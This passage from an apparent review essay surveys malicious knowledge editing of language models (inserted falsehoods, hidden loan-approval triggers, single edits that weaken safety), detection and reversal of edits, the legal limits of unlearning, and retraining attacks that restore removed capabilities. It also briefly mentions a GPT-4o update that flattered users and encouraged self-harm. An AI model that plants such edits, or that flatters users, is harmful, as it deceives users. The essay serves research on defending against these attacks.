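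The claims about availability and cost are well supported. Public software covers most methods, and most edits are quick once any preparation is done.

Effectiveness varies more than the position paper implies. It cites a 99.8% success rate for ROME, but that comes from the usual kind of editing test, which Yang and colleagues found to be far too lenient. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, provide more relevant figures. They inserted false claims, such as that vaccines contain microchips, and counted how often the model then repeated the claim when asked. Before the edits, it did so at most 5% of the time:

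| Model | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer | Claim placed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 88% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85% | 29% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73% | 35% | 95% |
| Alpaca 7B | 45% | 78% | 94% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 71% | 97% |

Putting a claim in the prompt is the most effective method of attack, but the claim is not stored in the weights, so it is a danger only where an attacker controls the model's input. Chen, Huang and colleagues also found that inserting one sexist sentence into Llama 3 made its answers to unrelated questions more biased, including questions about race and religion.

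The researchers ran the edited Llama 3 on standard benchmarks to test whether people would notice the edit. After ROME inserted a false claim, the model's average score fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on one set of general questions and from 35.8% to 35.2% on another. Ordinary quality checks would miss such an edit. However, a broad benchmark could hardly detect one changed fact, so these results don't show that a test designed to find such edits would miss it too.

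### Safety lost after one edit

In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) tested whether a single edit can weaken a model's safeguards more generally. They used ROME to insert the answer to one harmful question, then asked other harmful questions and had GPT-4 judge the replies. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the share of unethical replies to other questions on the edited topic rose from 28% to 59%, averaged over six sensitive topics. For questions about weapons technology, it rose from 35% to 74%.

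On other topics, the average share of unethical replies rose only from 31% to 34%. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the damage spreads across topics, but the increase is too small to be strong evidence. The effect on the same topic as the edit was also much weaker in other models, where the average rose from 30% to 33% in Mistral 7B and from 16% to 24% in Gemma 7B. On some topics, the edited model gave fewer unethical replies than before. The inserted answers were harmful, so the study does not show that a harmless edit, such as updating a prime minister's name, would make a model less safe.

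The position paper also describes hidden triggers, such as a phrase that could make a bank's model approve any loan application containing it. In one study, such a trigger survived later fine-tuning. In another, edited models passed false claims to unedited ones during conversations, though the researchers had also trained the edited models to be persuasive.

### Sharing, awareness and the replies

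Youssef, Zhao and colleagues point out that when someone publishes an altered model on a site such as Hugging Face, nobody checks whether it came from the training its uploader describes. They imagine a model that summarises news well but also contains a few political falsehoods. The weakness is real, but they describe no case of someone exploiting it this way.

Their evidence on awareness is weaker. They observe that most AI rules in early 2025 focused on training and its data, although the EU's AI Act did cover deliberate tampering. They also argue that users who notice a false answer will assume it is an ordinary mistake. That is plausible, but they do not report asking users or the companies that host models.

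They answer several objections. One is that editing ruins models. Long series of edits do ruin them, but an attacker may need only one edit, and improved versions of ROME avoid the collapses that single edits sometimes caused. Another objection is that most people use closed models, which outsiders cannot edit. They reply that journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee could edit a closed model.

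The most serious objection is that editing adds nothing new, because ordinary fine-tuning can do similar harm. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues reply that edits are more precise, and so can escape tests for general patterns of bias or falsehood. They also estimate that fine-tuning needs hundreds or thousands of examples to change a fact. The results of Chen, Huang and colleagues count against that estimate. They fine-tuned a single layer to insert one claim at a time, which nearly matched ROME on two models, beat it on a third, and also barely affected benchmark scores.

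Specialised editing methods therefore make an existing attack more reliable and less resource-intensive on some models, but banning them would not prevent the attack. There is a stronger case for verifying published models, and the position paper calls for such checks to cover fine-tuning as well. The current risk remains uncertain because these experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights and nobody has measured how many edited models are circulating.

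### Detecting and reversing edits

Edits leave traces in a model, which is often unusually confident about an edited fact. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) uses this to train a detector on the model's activations and token probabilities. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that were flagged, was about 50% on unedited models. It was 91–98% for ROME and 74–89% for MEMIT, but only 54–81% for MEND and 62–76% for MALMEN, which, like MEND, trains a separate editor.

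The detector checks facts one at a time, so the user needs a list of facts to check. In its best result, 98.6% of the facts it flagged had been edited. If half the test facts were edited, it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. At that rate, someone who checked 10,000 facts to find one edit would get about 140 false alarms. The user must also know which editing method the attacker used, and the study did not cover fine-tuning. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) confirms that detectors do not generalize well to unfamiliar editing methods.

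Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, examined the weights, so they did not need a list. They trained part of a model to read an edited weight matrix and output the answer the edit inserted. For a false claim linking vaccines to microchips, for example, this would reveal "microchips" but not that the claim concerns vaccines.

To reverse an edit, they used the fact that any matrix equals a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size:

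W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

ROME also adds a rank-one matrix, and it has to be strong enough to override the old answer. The edit therefore tends to show up among the largest terms, and a defender can delete those and keep the rest. In GPT2-XL, deleting one term restored 87% of the original answers. In Llama 3 the edit was spread over several terms, and deleting one restored only 5%. These are the results for ROME when they deleted 15 terms:

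| Model | Inserted answer identified | Original answer restored | Inserted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99% | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 98% | 79% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 63% | 25% |

Llama 3 performed about as well on six language tasks after the reversal as before it. The main experiments reversed one edit at a time and compared only the next token, so some restored answers may differ in later tokens. These results show that ROME edits can often be reversed without the original model, although *Benchmarking Safety Risks* describes weight edits as difficult to reverse without it.

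A published model may also contain edits that its owner wants to keep. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) made 100 edits to each of three models, then reversed either one or 50 of them. In most settings, the models' answers after reversal matched the intended answers nearly as often as a reference model's did.

Reversing an edit helps a defender, but it is a problem for anyone who edits a model to protect privacy. If deleting a few terms restores the original answer, the edit left that answer in the weights. The experiments reversed edits that inserted false facts, not refusals, but a developer who used ROME to replace a phone number with "I don't know" should expect someone to try the same procedure.

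### What the reviews tell readers about misuse

Surveys of model editing raised the possibility of misuse early. *Has this Fact been Edited?* cites the 2023 survey by Wang, Zhu and colleagues on malicious edits, and the survey by Mazzia and colleagues on the danger of embedding harmful biases. Both surveys came out before the experiments by Hazra, Layek and colleagues and by Chen, Huang and colleagues, so they could not report how well such attacks work.

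The 2025 position paper covers the subject most fully. It reviews four kinds of attack and the defences against them, and concludes that the field has largely overlooked the risks. Its summaries are worth checking against the experiments because it argues for one side, as the case of Hazra, Layek and colleagues shows. It has also dated quickly, since it lists reversing weight edits as future research and four of its five authors published a method for doing so within months.

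## The case that unlearning cannot deliver legal compliance

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by a large group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, argues that unlearning cannot satisfy the law on its own. For a company that has to delete some of a model's training data, unlearning seems cheaper than retraining or withdrawing the model, both of which are expensive. The paper accepts that unlearning methods change models, but it identifies five "mismatches" between those changes and what laws are meant to achieve.

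### The five mismatches

**Suppression does not replace removal.** Making a model refuse to give out a woman's phone number would probably not satisfy a law that requires the company to remove the record. Other laws may accept suppression. If the number leaked anyway, a judge might ask how, because a leak in ordinary use is worse for the company than one that took a deliberate attack.

**Removal does not ensure suppression.** A model retrained without the phone number may still generate it. Bogen and colleagues also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. These included people's own photographs, some of which showed Mickey Mouse, but no unlicensed copyrighted images of the character. The model still draws a recognisable Mickey when a user enters "Mickey Mouse". Even perfect removal of the unlicensed images could not have prevented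 this, because the model was not trained on any.

The developer could delete the personal photographs too, but it is hard to know where to stop. To be sure that a model never draws Spider-Man, the developer might have to delete everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

A model's outputs depend on what the user types as well as on the model itself. If someone enters a man's address and other details, even a model retrained without his records may infer his state of health.

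**Liability can depend on how an output is used.** Someone who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it private is unlikely to be liable under US copyright law, but they might be if they sell it, and they may have a defence if they publish it as a parody. No change to the model can separate these cases, because the picture is the same in all three.

**Unlearning has side effects.** To keep a model from drawing anything too similar to Mickey Mouse, a developer might have to make it forget other cartoon mice, even though those infringe no one's rights. Suppressing Spider-Man could also block lawful parodies and other superheroes with similar colours.

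The point about uses is true but not specific to unlearning, since it applies equally to filters, search engines and photocopiers. Better methods may reduce side effects. The gap between removal and suppression is harder to close, because removal can do no better than a model retrained without the data.

### Whether the right to erasure reaches the weights

Article 17 of the GDPR requires companies to erase personal data without undue delay, but only in certain cases, such as when someone withdraws the consent the company relied on. It has exceptions, including for legal obligations, the public interest and some research, and it does not mention trained models. Researchers commonly assume that it covers them, which Bogen and colleagues call "very much up for debate". They consider it extreme to delete a whole model trained on thousands of people's data because one person asked.

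The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, declined in December 2024 to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous (Opinion 28/2024). Under the opinion, a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could get personal data out of it by means they are reasonably likely to use. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

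The opinion makes recovery experiments legally relevant, though it does not settle how a company must carry out an erasure request. Once a model's weights are public, a regulator could reasonably consider a short retraining run a likely means of extraction. The same attack is much less likely against a closed chatbot that customers cannot fine-tune.

Enforcement has given little guidance so far. Xu and colleagues note that Italy's privacy regulator fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but the decision was set aside after the company challenged it in court.

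Even where the law clearly requires deletion, companies would have difficulty retraining their models in time. California gives them 45 days to respond to a request, which they can extend to 90. Retraining every 45 days would mean doing so eight times a year, and pre-training alone can take weeks or months.

The company also has to find the data. Deletion laws are usually written for a clear unit of data, such as everything linked to one user account, but training data is rarely organised by person. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a man's request to delete his photographs from an image generator's training data would cover family pictures, or pictures in which he appears in the background. The company risks leaving some of his data in place or removing other people's.

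If the man objects that the company used his pictures without consent, deleting them and retraining the model may be enough, even if it can still infer things about him from data that others agreed to share. If he objects to what the model reveals, deletion may not help. California's regulators treat an inference about a person as personal information when a company uses it to build a profile, so in California the man could have rights over the inference itself.

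### Whether a model contains the works it learned from

US copyright law protects a work's expression, but not the facts or ideas in it. Courts judge whether a possible copy is "substantially similar" to the original, and no formula can capture that judgement. A method that suppresses drawings similar to one picture of Mickey Mouse may therefore miss those similar to another. Bogen and colleagues add that no unlearning method can recognise fair use, which permits some copying for purposes such as criticism, and that courts themselves find fair use difficult to determine.

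Unlearning is also unreliable evidence of whether a particular work caused a model's output. Suppose an artist sues because a model produced something close to her painting. The company retrains the model without the painting, gets a similar picture and argues that her work was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because copies or adaptations of the painting may remain in the training data. If the retrained model drew something different, that would not prove the artist's case either, because two models trained on identical data can also give different results.

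They leave aside whether the weights themselves contain copyrighted works. Courts have since begun to decide that question, with conflicting results.

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the judges found copies of song lyrics both inside the model and in its answers. EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The judges accepted this exception for assembling the training data, but not for lyrics memorised in the model. They ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

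Under this ruling, an output filter alone would stop only part of the infringement, because the lyrics would still be in the weights. In *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the law firm Bird & Bird says the judges recognised that removing data from a trained model is hard, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm suggests filters, internal rules, licences and retraining. Of these, only a licence or retraining deals with the stored copy. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026).

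The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against the music generator Suno over six songs. According to Conventus Law, GEMA gave the model each song's lyrics, title and style, and the model produced a recognisable version of the original melody. The prompts contained no melody, so the judges concluded that it came from the weights. They did not require an exact copy, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards detail. Suno objected that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data, but the judges replied that GEMA claimed only that the weights held six songs.

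This is a sensible test because, as in the better recovery experiments, the prompt did not supply the answer. But it sets a strict standard for suppression. Some prompts had to be repeated many times before a match appeared, in one case 176 times. The judges still held that the songs reached the public, because the service had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024. If each visitor had entered a prompt that worked once in 176 attempts, about 12,500 would have received the song. A method that only makes an output rare may therefore not be enough, although Suno can appeal the ruling.

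Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticizes the Munich judges in the OpenAI case for treating selected outputs as proof that the lyrics were fixed in the model, as in a digital library. Outputs are generally an unreliable guide to a model's contents, but if a model without search produces long stretches of lyrics that were not in the prompt, the information must have come from its weights. The outputs don't show which training document the lyrics came from, which would matter to a developer trying to delete them.

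Okoń argues in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that courts cannot easily apply remedies to a model when nobody can selectively remove a memorised work. Okoń also argues that treating memorisation as infringement would favour closed models over open ones.

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store Getty's photographs. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* explains. If the High Court's view stands, a developer in Britain may have little reason under copyright law to remove anything from a model's weights, whereas one in Germany may have to.

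The EU's highest court may not resolve the conflict soon. It is considering a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its chatbot Gemini. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges on 3 November to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing indicated that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar still considers training on protected works usually lawful under the text and data mining exception, if the company had lawful access to them. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to.

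In the United States, more than 100 lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect that, under current law, courts will find a copy in the weights only if someone can easily extract the work, though they consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Both also contributed to the paper by Bogen and colleagues, and Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits.

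Under that approach, a developer who suppressed a novel in the weights until it was hard enough to extract might no longer hold a copy in the legal sense, even if the information remained. The data protection board's test for anonymity also depends on extraction. In both copyright and data protection, a company may therefore need to show how well its model resists recovery, which few unlearning studies measure thoroughly.

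### Reasonable effort, filters and exact deletion

A company could reply that the law often requires reasonable effort, not perfection. Bogen and colleagues largely agree, noting that some laws make exceptions when deletion would take disproportionate effort. They advise judges and regulators to decide what counts as a reasonable best effort for each purpose. For example, a regulator might expect a company to remove particular training data and suppress related outputs, but not seek a massive fine if the model still produced something similar. They conclude, more mildly than their title suggests, that unlearning can be part of complying with the law but that a company should not present it as a guarantee.

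The Munich rulings show that courts may be less forgiving. In the Suno case, the judges placed the risk of memorisation on the provider. They added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the text and data mining exception does not cover training on protected works. US copyright law also allows heavy penalties, including the destruction of infringing material, so a company that relies on having made a good effort takes a considerable risk.

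Another reply is that filters may be enough for some duties. In 2019, the EU's highest court ruled on requests for Google to remove links from searches for people's names. Google had to suppress the links in the European versions of its search engine, but did not necessarily have to delete the information from its underlying storage. Bogen and colleagues consider output suppression the closest equivalent for generative AI. They expect a regulator would judge such a filter by how hard it is to extract the information once the filter is in place.

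A regulator could reasonably expect more of an AI company than of a search engine, because the AI company chose the training data and made the model itself, while a search engine directs people to pages that others have published. Filters also create a privacy problem, since a system that must never reveal the woman's phone number may have to keep a copy of it. Facebook had the same problem when it asked people to upload intimate images of themselves so that it could recognise and remove copies elsewhere on the platform.

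Exact unlearning, such as SISA or Abdullah's replay, would answer the objection that suppression is not a substitute for removal, but it would not guarantee anything about the model's outputs. That may not matter if a law concerns only the model's training data, but it does if the person wants the chatbot to stop revealing the number.

Bogen and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to decide first whether a law is meant to control what a model learned from or what it produces. They suspect that in many cases people care mainly about outputs. They also recommend that researchers test each method against a specific law and evaluate whole systems, including filters. Whoever builds a service with an open-weight model has to add the filters, because the weights cannot contain them.

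They end by advising readers to give up hope of a model that can do "everything but X". They compare this hope to what the computer scientist Ed Felten called the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Nobody can build a computer that runs every program except those that infringe copyright, because the same flexibility makes both possible. They also doubt that technical solutions will improve much soon. That forecast may prove wrong, but their main argument does not depend on it.

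### Whether privacy is the best use of unlearning

Barez and colleagues doubt that unlearning can control dangerous capabilities, but call privacy and legal compliance its "most viable application". They reason that privacy requests involve specific, identifiable data points, whereas a dangerous capability can re-emerge from harmless knowledge.

The two papers conflict less than this phrase suggests. Barez and colleagues rank the uses of unlearning against one another, so privacy could be the most promising use even if unlearning doesn't meet legal requirements. They also recognise that legal rules treat data as either deleted or not deleted, while existing tests can only indicate how likely it is that a model has lost the information. They leave privacy out of their main analysis because other surveys already cover it, and they give little evidence for their favourable verdict.

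The main disagreement is about how easy it is to identify personal data. Bogen and colleagues doubt that a company can find everything a request covers, or even determine the request's scope. The account by Barez and colleagues partly supports this doubt. They write that to protect privacy, unlearning methods must find and remove factual knowledge about individuals. But such facts can come from many records, including ones that nobody has identified.

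They also differ on approximate methods. Barez and colleagues see promise in approximating the removal of training data to comply with privacy law. Bogen and colleagues leave regulators to decide whether an approximation is enough, and they classify most methods for language models as suppression.

The request determines which paper gives better guidance. If the woman's phone number appears in three documents that the developer can find, the task is as well defined as Barez and colleagues assume, though the developer still needs a method that removes the number. If people have copied the number into forum posts that nobody can trace, the developer faces the problem Bogen and colleagues describe even before choosing a method.

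## The case that unlearning cannot be the main protection against dangerous capabilities

In May 2024, an interim report for the AI Seoul Summit stated that unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for making explosives and chemical and biological weapons, or for carrying out cyberattacks. Bogen and colleagues cite this as an example of hopes that unlearning cannot fully meet. Barez and colleagues make the fullest case against relying on it, concluding that unlearning can be one part of a broader safety effort but that developers need other ways to control dangerous capabilities.

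Some premises of the case against relying mainly on unlearning would hold even for a perfect method: a model can rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge, the same knowledge can serve defence and attack, and losing it can weaken the model's own safeguards. Two other premises are that nobody can yet verify removal and that retraining reverses it. Better methods could in principle overcome those two problems.

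### Objections that apply even to perfect unlearning

Barez and colleagues argue that even if a developer removes all of a model's knowledge about one dangerous chemical synthesis, the model may find another route using its remaining knowledge of ordinary chemistry, just as it might reconstruct a software exploit from basic programming concepts. They regard knowledge as fairly localized, whereas a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different subjects. Bogen and colleagues similarly point out that school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but removing all of it would be excessive.

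This premise rests on argument. Barez and colleagues write that the problem is evident even after successful unlearning, but they describe no experiment in which a model lost a dangerous capability and then rebuilt it from harmless knowledge. *Connecting the Dots* showed that a model can infer an unstated fact from scattered clues, though unreliably, and a dangerous capability takes more than one such inference. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from training data that has passed a safety filter. The premise probably becomes stronger as models get better at reasoning, because they then need fewer stored facts.

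The user can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks the model to explain the difficult parts, or who needs only one harmless detail about a reaction. Whether the answer is dangerous depends on what the user already knows, which a developer cannot control by changing the model's weights.

The dual-use premise is easier to accept, since a description of a software vulnerability can help one person repair a program and another attack it. Barez and colleagues point out that a model would have to share such information in trusted settings and withhold it elsewhere, which requires access control as well as unlearning. Bogen and colleagues add the example of models that suggest new drug molecules. These models are meant to reduce the expertise needed for drug discovery, and finding out whether a suggested molecule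 is safe takes laboratory work and trials.

Some knowledge has both uses by definition, but experiments have to measure how much useful ability a model loses along with the dangerous part. The results so far support Barez and colleagues. RMU, for example, reduced a model's virology score to about the level of guessing. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the company Reflection, report similar trouble with a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried to make the model Qwen3 8B forget the programming language Perl while keeping Python and Bash. Five runs edited all 36 layers and included Bash among the examples to retain, but all five damaged the model's Bash ability beyond the set limit before the model had lost enough Perl.

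Barez and colleagues also expect developers to keep discovering new forms of a capability after their first attempt to remove it. Each further round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have damaged, so the losses can add up.

The premise about safeguards also rests mainly on reasoning. A model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to notice and avoid them in a new setting. Barez and colleagues cite one earlier study by Longpre and colleagues, but no test of whether this happens with an unlearned model. A company that runs its own service could avoid the problem by removing the knowledge from the main model and keeping it in a separate filter. This does not help with a downloaded model, because the user can leave out the filter.

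### Whether anyone can verify removal

Barez and colleagues support their premise about verification partly with experiments in which models passed the usual tests but later revealed the supposedly removed knowledge. They also argue, from reasoning rather than experiments, that a test would have to rule out every indirect way of rebuilding a capability.

Proud and Fram provide a more recent example of misleading tests. They trained two copies of Qwen3 8B to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 test questions. They then had a weaker model suggest possible answers and asked the trained copies whether each was correct. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the copies picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. However, the suggestions revealed much of the answer. Over all 159 questions, the weaker model's most frequent suggestion was right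 85.2% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the copies' choices. The experiment shows that a model's refusal rate is weak evidence of what it knows, but it doesn't measure precisely how much the copies still knew.

Even proof that information is gone may not be enough to protect an open-weight model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives theoretical examples in which a developer has excluded the data exactly, yet one training step recovers the lost performance, because a model can lack a fact and still be able to learn it quickly. A guarantee for an open-weight model must therefore also limit how quickly an attacker can recover the capability through training.

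Some researchers hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could confirm that a capability is gone. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) makes this seem less likely soon. Anthropic's interpretability team is moving from trying to explain neural networks fully to safety work that can produce results within 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Its tools for translating internal activity into text already support monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Certifying that a capability is absent would probably require a nearly complete account of the model's mechanisms.

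### Training models to resist retraining

Experiments best support the premise that retraining can undo unlearning. Several teams have restored removed knowledge with brief fine-tuning, so developers of newer methods have tried to make this harder.

Tamper-resistant training (TAR), by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates someone fine-tuning the model on the forbidden subject during training, then adjusts the starting weights so that such fine-tuning achieves less. Shankar and colleagues describe this as computationally intensive, and Barez and colleagues write that methods of this kind also reduce stability and performance on harmless tasks. Later evaluations give little reason to rely on defences added after pre-training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues, among others, in which models recovered their performance after relatively little fine-tuning.

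A defence may also protect only against the attack its designers anticipated. Proud and Fram trained three copies of Qwen3 8B to keep refusing when someone cancels the direction in the activations that produces refusals. These copies still refused at least 89% of the time under that attack, while three copies with ordinary refusal training never refused. But fine-tuning removed most refusals from all six copies by the first check, after eight steps.

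Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why retraining works so quickly. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along the others. Standard unlearning mostly changes the shared directions, and related text easily changes them back. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive

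recovery along a direction ≈ 1 − e^(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c · σ² is 1 for a shared direction and 0.01 for a minor one, three steps restore 95% of the change along the first and 3% along the second. By this formula, 300 steps would restore 95% along the minor direction too, so concentrating on minor directions would only buy time. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that these directions hold details particular to each text, which training on other texts cannot reliably restore.

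Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), leaves the shared directions out of the unlearning loss. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design, retraining on some forgotten questions and testing on others. The base method, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks away from their original values. CIR, by Sondej and Yang, removes shared directions from the weight updates. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 57.6% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly:

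| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| With MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 82% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

The combination is a large improvement and lowered the model's MMLU score only from 65.1% to 64.7%. CIR accounts for more of the gain than MCU. The main tests covered retraining, and Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks and quantization to later work.

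Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, report forgetting that they call "almost irreversible". Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea", but measures its error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. If the model gives the next token of the refusal a probability q, the strength of the push on the token scores is

2(1 − q) with the ordinary loss, and q(1 − q) · ln((1 + q)/q) with JensUn

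q is small at the start. If it is 0.01, the two values are 1.98 and about 0.05. JensUn therefore starts gently, which gives the retain term time to protect the model's other abilities.

Singh and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on 100 questions about little-known history, such as the Cod Wars. Before unlearning, the model answered 76% of them correctly in at least one of many wordings. Afterwards it answered none correctly. They then retrained an unlearned model on the forgotten questions from two of the five topics. It correctly answered 5% of the questions on the other three topics after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. This is strong resistance, but they chose these facts partly because they have few connections to other knowledge. Dangerous biology has many such connections, and a capability is harder to isolate than a date or a name.

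Pruning can also resist retraining, but with greater drawbacks. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting weights to zero if they matter much more for the forgotten material than for other material. Text can change a weight during training only if it activates the weight's input, so harmless text should do little to restore weights that mainly respond to the forgotten material. The argument is weaker if the attacker also has the forgotten material.

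Pruning Qwen2.5 14B lowered its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and retraining on harmless text did not raise it. But the estimated share of these questions the model could answer without guessing fell only from 44% to 24%, so much of the targeted knowledge remained. Pruning also lowered the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%. In a separate test on TOFU's invented authors, an attacker with both the forgotten and the retained material raised extraction strength from 0.07 to 0.15 in a pruned Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.05 to 0.76 in an RMU model.

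### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

Developers can also filter dangerous text out of the training data before pre-training, which leaves less to remove later. Casper and colleagues report that the filter from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

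According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to give durable protection when it removes text about whole areas of science or engineering, but not when it targets niche topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. Wallace and colleagues found that one version of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much text they removed, which makes it hard to explain why results differ.

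Glarou and Jaggi tested whether suppression during pre-training could strengthen a filter. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to about 1 billion weights from scratch. After removing the most medical fifth of the text, they trained on the remainder. In DETER, they also took one gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted new ones as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. For the largest models, this took:

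| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| The same filter, followed by RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 2.09 million |

Enough further training restored the lost performance under every method. Undoing DETER took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing the document filter, and this advantage grew with model size, from about three times in the smallest models. DETER also barely changed the loss on general text. However, the 2.09 million tokens needed to undo it are only about 0.01% of the model's pre-training data, which is a small obstacle to a determined attacker.

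Predicting medical papers is an imperfect measure of medical knowledge, because a model can improve at it by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary. In longer attacks, the DETER models remained worse than the document-filtered models on medical question benchmarks, although their results converged with those of the token-filtered models. The protection may therefore last somewhat longer than the table suggests, but an attacker would probably start with a much larger model that learns faster.

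Distillation, in which a new model learns by copying an existing one's outputs, might not pass on hidden knowledge. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, for example, the copy that started from random weights had almost no head start in learning Korean. A developer could unlearn the target in one model and then train a fresh one on its outputs. Training a fresh model is expensive, though Lee and colleagues also propose a cheaper variant that starts from a partly scrambled copy of the unlearned model. The fresh model would also learn anything dangerous that the unlearned model's outputs still revealed. Proud and Fram plan to test a related approach, which damages the weights more deeply and then restores harmless behaviour by copying a model trained on filtered data.

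None of these approaches helps if the dangerous text is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use such information when someone supplied it. Filtering also leaves a model with harmless knowledge, and according to Barez and colleagues, the model might rebuild the dangerous capability from it.

### Open weights and models behind an interface

Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Proud and Fram add that an attacker with sufficient computing power could train a model from scratch, so no change to the weights can make a capability permanently unavailable. The value of unlearning therefore depends on whether recovering a capability takes more resources than an attacker has, not on whether recovery is eventually possible. In experiments so far, recovery has usually taken few resources.

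A company that serves a model through an interface does not depend on unlearning alone, because it still controls the service. For example, Casper and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that outside testers had found to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and people now download that model more than 3 million times a month. For a closed model, imperfect unlearning can still be worthwhile because an attacker must also get past the company's other protections.

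If customers fine-tune a closed model, the company can repair the unlearning afterwards, but only while it controls the weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents K-FADE, a method that does not resist full fine-tuning by itself, but whose weight change the company can apply again after a customer's training. On WMDP, reapplying the change preserved much of the unlearning effect, and this worked significantly better with K-FADE than with the competing methods.

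A developer who releases a model's weights cannot withdraw them later. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend staged releases, in which a developer first offers limited access and watches for problems. Removing knowledge from the weights matters most for open-weight models, but those are also the models where attackers can most easily reverse the removal.

In Reflection's experiments, Proud and Fram required a method to remove a capability selectively, withstand attacks on the weights and leave neighbouring skills intact. No method they tested met all three requirements. Editing a single layer of Qwen3 8B removed about half of its Perl ability without unacceptable damage in all five runs, but training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability. Editing every layer was hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46% to 11% within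 six training steps, leaving little chance to stop at the right point.

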